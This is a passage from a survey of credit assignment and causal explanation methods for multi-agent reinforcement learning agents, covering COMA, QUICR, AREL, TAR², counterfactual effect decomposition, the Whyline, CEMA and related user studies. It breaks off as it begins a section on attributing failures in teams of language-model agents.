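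We can work out the credits for the two robots by hand. If we remove A at step 2, B finds the door locked, so the pickup gets a credit of 1. If we remove A at step 8, the parcel still arrives because B already has the key, so the idle turn gets a credit of 0. Both credits are what a user would want.

But suppose A had made its idle turn at step 4, while it was still carrying the key. Removing A from that moment on also removes the handover at step 5, so the delivery fails, and the idle turn would get a credit of 1 that is due to the later handover. The null action measures what an agent contributes from a given moment onward, which matches the contribution of a single action only if the agent does nothing important later.

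Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert had already considered other replacements in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. One is an average action, which combines a fraction of each available action and is not a move the agent could actually make. They found that using this average action usually makes the credit more sensitive to the agent's own behaviour than removing the agent does.

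COMA assigns credit by comparing the result of an agent's action with the average result over the agent's possible actions. This is circular because the average depends on how often the agent takes each action. Once the agent starts to learn from the new credit, its behaviour changes and the average is out of date.

### Learning methods that cover both problems

Agogino and Tumer (2006), in *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, avoid simulating the rest of the run by removing the agent for only one step at a time. QUICR stands for "Q Updates with Immediate Counterfactual Rewards". Ren, in *Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems*, writes out the rule:

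Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ(sₜ) − rₜ(sₜ without this agent) + highest Q value in the next state

The subtraction handles the structural problem by removing the other agents' share of the reward at that moment. Q-learning then handles the temporal problem by passing the remaining reward back to earlier actions.

The method did well where the two problems are nearly separate, as when each step's reward depends on where the agents are at that moment. In a traffic problem, it did significantly better than Q-learning with counterfactual rewards that consider only a single step. In grid worlds, it improved performance up to tenfold. In *Reinforcement Learning in Large Multi-agent Systems*, Agogino and Tumer (2005) had used it with hundreds of agents and found the greatest gains, up to 300%, in the largest systems they tested.

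In the robots' delivery, the rule gives A no credit for the pickup. The only reward comes at step 10, when B and the parcel are already at the destination. Removing A at that step changes nothing, so A's reward is 0 at every step. A contributed to the outcome through B, and a counterfactual that removes A for one step can't detect that.

More recent methods have a neural network learn the credit from many complete runs. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) introduces one such method, AREL. Its network first uses attention to relate what each agent observes at one step to what that agent observed earlier. It then uses attention again to relate the agents to one another at each step. The network predicts a reward for every step and is trained to make these rewards add up to the actual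 reward at the end of the run.

AREL processes the agents separately but gives only one number per step for the whole team. It could give step 2 a high reward, but that number wouldn't show whether the reward was due to A's pickup or B's driving. Xiao and colleagues also design the network so that swapping two agents of the same type makes no difference. In their example, two agents have to press two buttons at once to open a door, and either agent can press either button. Ignoring which agent does what speeds up learning, but a user may want to know exactly that.

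Many different sets of step rewards can add up to the same total. To choose among them, AREL favours rewards that vary little from step to step, because agents learn slowly from rare rewards. An explainer would usually prefer to put most of the credit on a few important steps instead.

AREL worked well as a training method. It earned higher rewards than three earlier methods in three simulated tasks with 15 agents, and it had the highest win rate on two of three maps in StarCraft battles. Removing the structural half of the network, which relates the agents to one another, significantly lowered rewards in one of the tasks, so that half does help.

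One sample run from Xiao and colleagues also gives slight evidence that AREL assigns credit sensibly. Three agents had to reach three different landmarks, and two of the agents were close to the same one. AREL's predicted reward was higher when those two moved towards different landmarks. A single run is too little to tell how often the credit would be right.

TAR², short for temporal-agent reward redistribution, does give a separate number to each agent at each step. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) presented its first version in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation*. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, calculate the credit with two weights:

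credit = weight of the step × agent's weight at that step × final reward

The step weights add up to 1 over the run, and the agents' weights add up to 1 at each step. If step 2 had a weight of 0.4, A had a weight of 0.9 at that step, and the team's reward were 1, the pickup would get a credit of 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36. All the credits in a run then add up to the team's reward, a property the difference utility lacks.

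The network learns the weights using attention over time, an approximation of the Shapley value across agents, and information about how the run ended. When Kapoor and colleagues removed the information about the ending, learning became much worse and less stable. This fits the idea behind hindsight credit, that an action's importance is easier to judge once the outcome is known.

Agents trained with TAR² reached higher returns than those trained with AREL and other methods in three football tasks and three StarCraft-like battles. One of the other methods gave every agent and step an equal share of the credit. Agents trained with it improved at first but soon stopped improving, much as Minsky's objection to equal shares would suggest.

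The formula has two drawbacks for explanation. If a failed delivery has a reward of 0, every action in it gets a credit of 0, as with hindsight credit. Because no weight is negative, an action that nearly ruined a successful delivery can't get a negative credit. Kapoor and colleagues leave to later work a detailed study of whether people can interpret the credits.

### The total effect of one action

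Triantafyllou and colleagues designed their method for explanation from the start. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, take one recorded run and one action in it, and calculate how a different action would have changed the outcome. They call this the total counterfactual effect:

total effect = expected outcome of this run with the other action − actual outcome

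The total effect of an action already addresses both problems, because the action belongs to one agent at one step. This effect is computed with a structural causal model like that of Li and colleagues, except that each state depends on the previous actions of all the agents.

The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or chooses another. At step 10 of one run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Failure counts as 0, so the total effect of overriding the AI is 0.82.

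This shows that the decision mattered, but not how. Vasopressors would have changed the patient's condition directly. That change would then have led the AI and the clinician to make different decisions in later rounds, which would also have affected the outcome.

### Through people or through the patient

Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these two routes by imagining a run in which the patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but from then on the AI and the clinician make the decisions they would have made if the patient had received vasopressors instead.

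| Version of the run | Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed | Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Alternative | Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The mixed run differs from the actual run only in the later decisions, so the increase of 0.374 between them is the part of the effect that passes through the agents. Switching from the mixed run to the alternative changes only the treatment at step 10 and its consequences for the patient, which adds 0.446. The two parts make up 46% and 54% of the total effect.

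The theorem behind the split is simple:

total effect = (mixed − actual) + (alternative − mixed)

Triantafyllou and colleagues call the first difference the total agent-specific effect. The second is the negative of their reverse state-specific effect, which is called "reverse" because it starts from the alternative run and undoes the change in the state. The proof is to add and subtract the mixed outcome, so the two differences always sum to the total effect.

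It might seem more natural to measure the state's part by changing the treatment and keeping all later decisions as recorded. But then the parts may not add up. Suppose robot A waited at step 2, had no key to hand over, and the delivery failed. Had A picked up the key, it would have handed it to B, and B would have opened the door. The total effect is 1, but neither route achieves anything alone:

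- If only the later actions change, A tries to hand over a key it doesn't have, and the delivery fails.
- If only the pickup changes, A has the key but never hands it over, and the delivery also fails.

Both effects are 0. The theorem avoids this problem by changing the later actions first and then the state, so the later actions get 0 and the change in the state gets the full 1.

We could also change the state first. The parts would still add up to 1, but the later actions would get all of it. The sepsis figures of 0.374 and 0.446 depend on the same choice of order. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, would remove this dependence and give each route 0.5 in the delivery case. Triantafyllou and colleagues average over orders only when they divide the agents' part among the individual agents.

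### Dividing the effect among agents

For this division, they let some agents respond to the change and hold the others to their recorded decisions. Doing this for every group of agents gives the inputs for the Shapley formula.

In the sepsis run, the AI gets more of the 0.374 than the clinician does. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this division to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with the current version of the AI may know what vasopressors do to a patient but not how the AI would react. If we excuse the clinician from predicting the AI's reactions, the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The AI's reactions must account for the other 26.5% of the total effect, or about 0.22, which leaves about 0.16 of the 0.374 for the clinician's own later decisions.

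To see how much the Shapley value matters, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed treatments with different levels of trust between the clinician and the AI. They tried every alternative action and kept the 8,728 with a total effect of at least 0.8. For each, they measured the effect that would pass through the clinician alone and through the AI alone. The sum of these two effects differed from the total effect through both agents by as much as 95%.

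The cause is probably the same as in the delivery. If success requires both the AI and the clinician to respond, letting only one of them respond achieves little. Shapley values add up to the total by definition, so the fact that they do doesn't show that the shares are right.

How the shares changed with trust is a better check. The clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less often, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. This is expected, because a clinician who never intervenes can't pass on an effect. The experiment covered only actions that would very probably have saved the patient, so it provides little evidence about actions with smaller effects.

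A second experiment had a less intuitive result. Two robots collected objects in a grid world, following instructions from a language model planner. In the recorded run, the second robot picked up a pink object and delivered it to the pink location. Triantafyllou and colleagues changed this action so that the robot picked up a green object instead. The planner then sent the robot to the green location.

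The division assigned all of the agents' part to the second robot and none to the first robot or the planner. The first robot's zero is easy to accept, because it behaved the same way in both runs. But the planner also got zero, even though its new instruction was the reason the second robot went to the green location.

The planner gets no credit because the method sets the robot's new movements directly, including those the planner ordered. When only the planner responds, the robot keeps its old movements, so the new instruction has no effect. This could mislead a user who wants to know who made the decision.

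If the planner had instead originally told the second robot to pick up the green object, the total effect would be the same as changing the pickup itself. But the whole effect would pass through the agents, because the planner can change the world only through the robots.

### Dividing the effect among steps

The part of the action's effect that passes through the state still has to be divided among time steps. In the sepsis run, this means finding when the patient's changed condition became important for the outcome.

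Triantafyllou and colleagues use a measure called the intrinsic causal contribution, which is based on uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how the patient would have responded to vasopressors, so the size of the state's part is uncertain. The method reveals the noise one step at a time, in order, and measures how much the uncertainty falls:

share of a step = reduction in variance at that step / total variance

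Each step then gets that share of the state's part. If the total variance were 0.20 and learning what happened at step 13 reduced it by 0.18, step 13 would get 90% of the state's 0.446, or about 0.40.

In the actual example, step 13 also gets nearly all the credit. If we knew what the patient's condition would have been at step 13, we could calculate the state's part with almost no uncertainty. Knowing the condition at any earlier step would help much less.

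Triantafyllou and colleagues then looked at 437 alternative actions from the simulated treatments, choosing cases where the state's part was large enough to divide and the run ended 4 to 10 rounds after the action. In most of them, a few steps got most of the credit, however long the run lasted. This could make explanations short, since a doctor would need to look at only a few moments.

But a step can be important without being uncertain. In the robots' delivery, nothing after the pickup is random, so there is no variance to divide. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't split the effect any further in such cases.

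The grid world shows the problem more clearly. The second robot crossed four squares with random penalties, which were lower when the robot carried an object of the matching colour. The average penalty was the same on all four squares, and carrying the green object reduced it by the same amount on each. Yet the four steps got different shares, which Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute to differences in how uncertain the penalties were. The shares show where a prediction could have gone wrong, but a user could easily mistake them for how much each step contributed.

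The method also keeps its two divisions separate. It gives one share to the AI for all its later decisions and one share to the patient's condition at step 13, but no share to the AI's decision at step 12. To find out whether that decision mattered, a user would have to ask about it as a new action with its own total effect.

### Computing the effects

Triantafyllou and colleagues sample the noise in four steps:

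1. Draw noise values that are consistent with the recorded run.
2. Change the chosen action, recompute the run with these values, and note the outcome and the agents' later decisions.
3. Restore the original action, but keep the new later decisions, and recompute the run to get the mixed outcome.
4. Repeat this many times and average the outcomes.

They estimated the effects from 100 samples. In the grid world, where they could calculate the correct values, those values always lay within the standard error of the estimates.

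The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of agents, because the Shapley value requires the effect of every group of agents. A known sampling method needs far fewer effects and still produces shares that add up to the total effect. Dividing credit over time takes less computation, which grows in proportion to the number of steps. Grouping neighbouring steps reduces it for long runs. If only one step matters, repeatedly halving the range can find it in about 10 tests for 1,000 steps.

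Slow agents add to the computing time, because each sampled run requires them to choose their actions again. In the grid world, the language-model planner took more than 90% of the time needed to sample a run.

### Different models, different counterfactuals

A deeper problem is that several causal models can fit the same data perfectly but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had acted differently. Researchers call such a counterfactual "not identifiable", and more computing time doesn't solve the problem.

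Suppose treatment 1 cures 50 out of 100 patients and treatment 2 cures 80. A patient received treatment 1 and wasn't cured. Would treatment 2 have worked? At least two models fit these figures:

- The 20 patients whom treatment 2 can't cure are also beyond the help of treatment 1. Of the 50 whom treatment 1 fails, treatment 2 would then cure 30, so the chance is 60%.
- The 20 patients whom treatment 2 can't cure all respond to treatment 1. Treatment 2 would then cure all 50 whom treatment 1 fails, so the chance is 100%.

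Even a perfect randomized trial couldn't settle this, because each patient gets only one treatment. The trial would show cure rates of 50% and 80% in both cases.

To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity. They put the possible values of each variable in an order, such as "not cured" before "cured", and assume that under any given treatment, a higher noise value never leads to a value earlier in that order. We can think of the noise as the patient's luck. Patients with enough luck to be cured by treatment 1 must then also be cured by treatment 2, which works for more people. This rules out the second model and leaves 60% as the only answer.

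Any set of transition probabilities and policies is compatible with the assumption, so no observed data can refute it. The 82% in the sepsis example and its division into 0.374 and 0.446 are therefore partly results of the assumption.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much the order of the values matters by repeating the sepsis experiments with five other random orders. The average results led to similar conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but every repetition still assumed monotonicity, and the answer for a single patient could change with the order even if the averages stay stable.

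They acknowledge that real systems often violate assumptions of this kind, and suggest reporting a range instead. In the example with two treatments, the range is 60% to 100%, which is enough to conclude that treatment 2 would probably have worked. But the shares of the agents and steps might then no longer add up to the total effect.

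## How does an interactive system turn credit into an answer?

Suppose a program has computed a credit for every action in the robots' delivery, and a user asks why robot A picked up the key. A table of credits would be a poor reply. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, split the job of answering into four steps:

1. Work out what the user is asking.
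2. Find the causes.
3. Select a few of them.
4. Express them in text, speech or pictures.

The measures of credit described so far all belong to the second step, but the other steps can change the answer just as much. A "why" question usually implies an alternative, which researchers call the foil. "Why did A pick up the key at step 2 and not later?" is mainly a temporal question, while "Why did A pick it up and not B?" is mainly a structural one. Users often leave the foil unsaid, and a program that guesses the wrong one answers a different question from the one the user meant.

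In a conversation, the program also has to answer follow-up questions. A user who learns that the delivery depended on the key may next ask who opened the door.

Nashed and colleagues consider each of the four steps a hard open problem. They focus on finding causes and assume that something else has already interpreted the question. Most of the systems below also avoid interpreting questions, either by offering a menu of them or by having a researcher write the question in code.

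### Tracing a program backwards

*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes an early tool that answers programmers' questions in Alice, a programming environment for interactive 3D worlds. When Ko and Myers watched people use Alice, 68% of the users' questions were about why something didn't happen. Commentators on StarCraft II, by contrast, almost never explained why a player didn't do something.

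In one example, a programmer called Ellen is making a Pac-Man game. The ghost touches Pac, who should shrink but doesn't. Ellen presses a "why" button, and the Whyline answers as follows:

1. It offers a menu of changes that happened or could have happened to each object, which it builds from the program's code. Ellen chooses "Why didn't Pac resize".
2. It finds the instruction that would have resized Pac and the condition that kept it from running.
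3. It traces the values in that condition back to the events that set them.
4. It shows these events on a chart, with time running from left to right and a separate row for each process running at the same time.

Ellen sees that the ghost was no longer chasing Pac because he had already eaten the big dot. Her program was working correctly, and she had missed him eating it.

The menu solves the problem of interpretation by limiting Ellen to questions that the tool can answer. Some of these questions have no chain of causes behind them, so the Whyline checks whether the event happened without any visible effect, or whether it is impossible because nothing in the code triggers it.

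Ko and Myers chose to show at most two conditions in an answer to a Why question, along with the events that set the values in them. Ellen can double-click an event to see what caused it, so the tool doesn't have to predict how far back in time she wants to go.

In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009), Ko and Myers rebuilt the tool for Java, which professional developers use for much larger programs. The user moves through a recording of the run, picks a moment and clicks something on the screen. The tool then searches backwards from that moment to answer a Why question, or forwards to answer a Why-not question.

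In one example, a drawing program paints a line in the wrong colour. The user asks where the colour came from and arrives at an instruction that used the green slider's value for blue. Users can follow up on any event by asking why an instruction ran or where a value came from. When tracing a value, the tool skips instructions that only passed it along. This keeps answers short but can hide a faulty instruction that should have changed the value, so users can turn the skipping off.

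The Whyline addresses both credit-assignment problems, because every event in an answer has a time and a place in the code. The program itself determines what depends on what, so the Whyline doesn't need a separate causal model. However, an answer can include something that made no difference to the outcome. If a robot's program calculates speed as 5 + 0 × battery level, a trace back from the speed includes the battery level, although changing it would not have changed the speed.

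The method would be of little use for an agent controlled by a neural network, because tracing back from one of its actions would lead through a huge number of calculations that mean nothing to the user. Explaining such an agent requires a smaller model made of things the user recognizes.

### A causal graph with actions on its edges

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. They then drew the outline of such a model by hand, using arrows to show which variables affect which others. Each arrow is labelled with an action, because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action. They call this an action influence model.

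The size of each effect comes from data. As the agent trains, a program records the state before and after each action and fits an equation for that action's effect. Two of these equations have the form:

supply depots afterwards = F(workers), when the agent builds a depot

army units afterwards = F(supply depots, barracks), when the agent trains units

To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the variables that bring a reward. For building a supply depot, which lets a player support more units, the chain is:

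build a depot → supply depots → army units → destroyed enemy units and buildings

Suppose a user asks why the agent built a depot instead of barracks, where soldiers train. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. The program calculates the conditions under which building barracks would have been the better choice, and gets the same figures except with 3 depots instead of 1. It then drops the figures that match and answers that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

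| Part of the answer | Where it comes from | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Building a depot, not barracks | The user's question | Neither, because the user has already picked the action |
| Having more depots | The difference between 1 depot and 3 | Structural: it picks one variable out of nine |
| A larger army | The middle of the chain; left out because it is 22 in both cases | Temporal: it would connect the depot to later fighting |
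| Destroying units and buildings | The end of the chain | Temporal, because the reward comes later, and structural, because it names the sources of reward |

The structural part of the answer is more specific than the temporal part. The chain puts the depot before the army and the army before the destruction, but it gives no times. The program doesn't check whether this depot contributed to destroying anything, so the answer explains the agent's choice rather than the outcome, and would be the same in a game the agent went on to lose. The wording also leaves out the most useful detail, that the agent had 1 depot and needed 3 according to the model.

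### Which links to leave out

A complete chain can be too long to read, so Madumal and colleagues define a "minimally complete" answer that keeps only the first link, which gives the immediate reason for the action, and the last, which gives the goal. Psychological research suggests that the goal is the most important part of explaining an action. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible, such as leaving out what the user already knows.

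In a team, this rule can remove exactly what the user needs. The chain for the delivery would be:

A picks up the key → A has the key → B has the key → the door is open → the parcel arrives

The minimally complete answer keeps the facts that A had the key, the door was open and the parcel arrived. It leaves out that B had the key, so the user doesn't learn that B was involved.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a later action to the answer. The idea came from an experiment in which 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations. Most mentioned a future action that depended on the current one. One participant wrote that "you need an army to attack", and that training marines makes this possible. A third of the participants had first seen causal explanations, which may have influenced what they wrote.

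Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second, and the second causes a third. For example, water from a storm makes a road icy the next day, and a car slips on the ice and crashes. The distal method trains a neural network to predict which later action the current one enables, and combines these predictions with the action influence model. If we extended the method to a team, it could produce the explanation "A picked up the key so that B could open the door", which includes the missing link.

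*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2022) separates the two problems more clearly than most systems do. Its agent plays text adventures, where a player may pick up a lamp long before reaching a dark room. As it plays, the agent builds a network of facts about the game, and it gives two kinds of explanation:

- An immediate explanation names the facts that received the most attention when the agent chose its action, such as "egg is interactable". This is structural.
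- A temporally extended explanation names a later step that the action made possible. For example, the agent climbed the tree because it needed to take the egg there. This is temporal.

To find the later step, a program searches hundreds of recorded games and calculates how often one step occurs in games that contain another. In every game where the agent opened the egg, it also took the egg, so the program treats taking the egg as necessary for opening it. Further filters remove pairs of steps that seem unrelated.

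Frequencies alone can't distinguish a habit from a requirement. If robot A turned on the spot in every delivery, every game with an open door would also contain the turn. The filters might catch this.

### Reasons at many time steps

The action influence model uses a single variable for "supply depots" at all times. Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, instead treat the same variable at two times as two possible causes. Their program builds a tree of reasons by repeating the same query for each cause it finds.

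They illustrate this with an invented patient, Hans, whose health is below average. The program has a causal graph in which every arrow has a positive or negative coefficient. It compares each cause with its average and chooses between two wordings:

- "because of", if the cause pushed his health in the direction observed, as his high age and his poor health the year before did
- "despite", if it pushed the other way, as his good nutrition did

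The program then looks for the causes of his poor health the year before, and so on to a chosen depth. This tree of causes grows quickly, so the program can keep only those with the largest coefficients. It also merges reasons that repeat from year to year, so the user reads that Hans's health has "consistently been below average over the last two years". The program can also trace an action forward to its expected effects.

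Each reason includes both a variable and a time, so the trees address both structural and temporal credit assignment. But selecting reasons by coefficient is a flawed way to explain individual cases, because a coefficient measures how strong an effect is in general. If last year's health has a coefficient of 0.6 and nutrition has one of 0.4, last year's health always ranks first, even for a patient whose health was barely below average that year and whose nutrition was terrible.

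The answers also depend on the graph being right and the relationships being roughly linear. Dhami and Kersting wrote the graph for Hans themselves. For an agent in a simple platform game, they had a program learn several graphs from 500 recorded runs, with a different graph depending on whether an enemy and a power-up were present. One method they used, Granger causality, treats one variable as a cause of another if its past values help predict the other. They say only that they assume the learned graphs are causal for the demonstration.

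### Causal models that nobody has to draw

Nashed and colleagues do not need a hand-drawn graph because they explain agents that plan. Such an agent already has a model of its task, consisting of the possible states, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. It chooses an action by calculating the value of each state from the states that can follow it. Nashed and colleagues treat this calculation as a structural causal model, so they can change an input, such as a reward, and check whether the agent would still choose the same action.

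One method scores causes with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. The causes can be rewards, transition probabilities, features of the current state or the values of future states. If a car moves to the right lane, the explanation might be that the car was in the left lane, a collision there was an estimated 2 seconds away, and the right lane was empty.

This solves the structural problem for the parts of the agent's decision. It also solves a temporal problem, because a reward several steps ahead can be a cause of the present action. But those steps are the ones the agent expected, so if its model of the road is wrong, the method can still explain the decision correctly but can't explain the accident that follows.

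The choice of responsibility measure also affects which causes the user hears about. Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of responsibility with Shapley values in four simulated tasks, keeping only the highest-ranked causes. The lists differed by roughly 10–20% on average. When an answer includes only one or two causes, such a difference can change it completely.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, need only a program that can simulate what might happen next. Their method, CEMA, explains the decisions of a self-driving car among other vehicles:

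1. Go back to a time before the action that the user asked about.
2. Simulate 100 ways in which the traffic could have continued from there.
3. Find which behaviour by other vehicles best predicts whether the car takes the action.
4. Compare the car's average rewards in the simulations with and without the action.

The third step gives causes in the surroundings, and the fourth gives the car's purpose. The selection rule follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives to what happened and pick the cause that correlates most strongly with the outcome across those alternatives.

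In one simulated conversation, a passenger asks why the car will change lanes and learns that this will shorten the trip. The passenger asks why, and learns that the vehicle ahead will be slower. The passenger asks why again, and learns that this vehicle will slow down and turn right. Each answer is short because the passenger selects the next cause by asking another question. The researchers coded these questions by hand, so the example doesn't test whether a program could understand them.

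CEMA addresses the structural problem by identifying a vehicle and what it did. Its temporal answer is coarser, because it only separates the time before the car's action from the time from then on. This still lets CEMA distinguish the other vehicle's earlier cut-in from its later slowdown. CEMA also found the main causes when researchers increased the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 possible features.

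But CEMA ranks causes by correlation, even though its data come from simulations. If robot A made its idle turn only after handing over the key, the turn would accompany B opening the door in every simulation, and CEMA might credit the turn. To rule this out, a researcher would have to remove the turn and keep the handover.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, get their model from the agent's training. Alongside the agent, they train a separate network for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase. They call these networks influence predictors. Each one learns from the rule:

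influence now = size of this source's reward + γ × highest influence in the next state

The rule ignores whether the reward is positive or negative, so the result measures how strongly a source can affect the agent from a given position. When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, a simulator runs both paths. The program compares the average influences along each path and might answer that the upper path passes near the stairs, so the lower one is safer.

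This resembles reward decomposition, but taking the highest next influence assumes, as HRA does, that the agent will act only to reach one source of reward. For the stairs, it assumes that the agent will try to fall down them. The stairs therefore have a high influence on an agent that walks safely past them, even though there may be hardly any chance that it will fall.

The predictors address structural credit assignment for sources of reward. They compare whole paths, so they don't show which step mattered most. Like the planner's model and CEMA, they explain a choice by what would probably have followed.

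| System | What it finds about time | What it finds about elements | Source of the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whyline | Earlier events in the recorded run | Instructions and values | The program itself |
| Action influence model | The order of expected effects, without times | State variables and sources of reward | Arrows drawn by hand, equations learned |
| Distal explanation | A later action that this one enables | Same as above | Same as above, plus a trained network |
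| Text-adventure agent | Later steps that this one usually precedes | Facts the agent's network attends to | Attention and recorded games |
| Explanation tree | The time of each cause | Variables | A graph written by an expert or learned |
| Planner's causal model | Expected future steps | Features, rewards and probabilities | The agent's own planning model |
| CEMA | Before the action, or from then on | Other vehicles' behaviour and the car's rewards | A simulator |
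| Influence predictors | Whole future paths | Sources of reward | Networks trained alongside the agent, plus a simulator |

Slow computation limits how interactive these systems can be. The Java Whyline works from a recording because analysing a program while it runs would slow it down too much. Madumal and colleagues prepared the answers for their experiment in advance. Nashed and colleagues point out that a system could in theory analyse all of a planner's decisions beforehand, but there are usually too many combinations of action and foil to cover. Their exact calculation of responsibility quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so they estimate it from a sample of alternatives.

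### Can people predict the agent better?

Researchers often test explanations by asking people what the agent will do next. Madumal and colleagues did this with 120 participants in four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of a StarCraft II agent, and all but one group could ask Why and Why-not questions about its actions. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who never made a prediction would score 8 out of 16.

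In the experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 81 people watched an agent find its way around a grid. Some objects were dangerous to the agent, but participants weren't told which. The program made sure that everyone's first prediction was wrong, then showed them an explanation. The researchers counted how many people got their next two predictions right.

| Experiment | Explanation | Result |
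|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Causal, from the action influence model | 10.90 points out of 16 |
| StarCraft II | Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| StarCraft II | Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| StarCraft II | None | 8.53 |
| Grid | Influence of each source of reward | 18 of 21 people right both times |
| Grid | Average expected reward of each path | 14 of 21 |
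| Grid | Map of expected rewards | 12 of 19 |
| Grid | None | 11 of 20 |

In StarCraft II, the simpler causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation or explanations naming a variable, but the more detailed causal ones did not. Participants also rated the simpler causal explanations higher than those naming a variable for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. The differences in trust and in how well participants felt they understood were not significant.

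In the grid experiment, the influence explanations were significantly better than no explanation. They also beat the other two types by a large margin, but that difference was not significant and, with about 20 people in each group, could be due to chance.

Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested understanding more directly in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and described how they thought it made decisions. One group saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, another saw saliency maps highlighting the parts of the screen that influenced it, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. This suggests that the two kinds of structural information complement each other,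 but doesn't show that both together are better than either alone.

These results are good evidence that some explanations help people understand an agent's behaviour. But the groups received different kinds and amounts of information, so the results are not evidence that correct credit helps more than a plausible story. In the grid experiment, for example, the influence explanation named the dangerous object, while another only compared average values of 9.84 and 9.66. An explanation that named the right object but gave a false reason might have worked just as well.

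Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well their predictors matched the agent. The combined predictors chose the same action as the agent 72–76% of the time, depending on the combination method, and more often where the influences were strong. This is a useful check on explanations of the agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether those choices had the effects described.

Predicting the next action is also a poor test of whether someone understands an outcome. Suppose robot A turns on the spot at step 8 of every delivery, and a user believes the turn unlocks the door. The user will predict the turn perfectly but be wrong about why the parcel arrives.

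### Preference, trust and finding the fault

Researchers have also tested which explanations people prefer. Nashed and colleagues had about 200 participants watch three driving clips and rank seven explanations of each. Four came from their causal method and three from earlier methods that use simpler rules. When two explanations used the same kind of information, participants preferred the one from the causal method.

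The kind of information seemed to matter at least as much as the method. Explanations from an earlier method, which described the car's situation, ranked above the causal explanations that referred to rewards or transition probabilities. The causal explanations could also be more complete. In one case, the earlier method's only explanation for the car moving right was that it was in the left lane, while the causal explanation also included the risk of a collision and the empty right lane. People may have preferred the extra detail without being able to tell whether it was correct.

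In a second experiment, also with about 200 people, the researchers told some participants that they were passengers and others that they could take control of the car. The groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations based on the values of future states. This is some evidence that a system should consider who is asking when it selects causes.

Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people write explanations of what a self-driving car did, then had another 200 people rate the best of these alongside CEMA's explanations. CEMA's scored at least as well, and people who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations reported slightly more trust than those who answered beforehand. The causes CEMA identified also agreed with experts' explanations. But the researchers did not test whether readers understood the car better, and a persuasive false explanation could also increase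 trust.

To separate correctness from plausibility, researchers could give two groups answers matched in wording and length, one naming the real cause and the other an equally believable wrong one. Both groups would then say what would have happened without the named cause, or repair the agent. None of these experiments made that comparison.

The Whyline experiments come closest, because a programmer usually has to find the real cause of a fault to fix it. In the first, Ko and Myers compared five people who built a Pac-Man game with the Whyline with four people from an earlier study who didn't have it. In six situations common to both studies, those with the Whyline solved the problem 7.8 times as fast on average. They completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six parts in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25 for those without it. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers improved the tool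 between sessions.

The Java experiment used two real bug reports. According to Ko and Myers, people with the Whyline succeeded about three times as often and worked about twice as fast as people with a standard debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and inspect it. This is much stronger evidence that tracing real causes is useful, although the Whyline also made the code easier to navigate. The Whyline could follow the program's actual instructions, but an explanation of a learned agent usually relies on a model that may be wrong.

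## How well can a reader of the record find the agent and step that caused a failure?

The Whyline could trace a fault back through a program's instructions. When a team of language-model agents fails, its developers usually have only a transcript of what each agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. Someone has to read the transcript and identify the agent and step responsible, a task researchers call failure attribution. It combines structural credit assignment, which finds the agent, with temporal credit assignment, which finds the step.

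Reading transcripts takes developers a lot of time, so since 2025 researchers have tested whether a language model can do it for them.

### The decisive step

Suppose a user asks a team of three agents what three adult tickets to an aquarium cost on a Sunday, including a booking fee of $2 per order. A Sunday ticket costs $22.50, so the right answer is $69.50. The run goes like this:

| Step | Agent | What the agent did |
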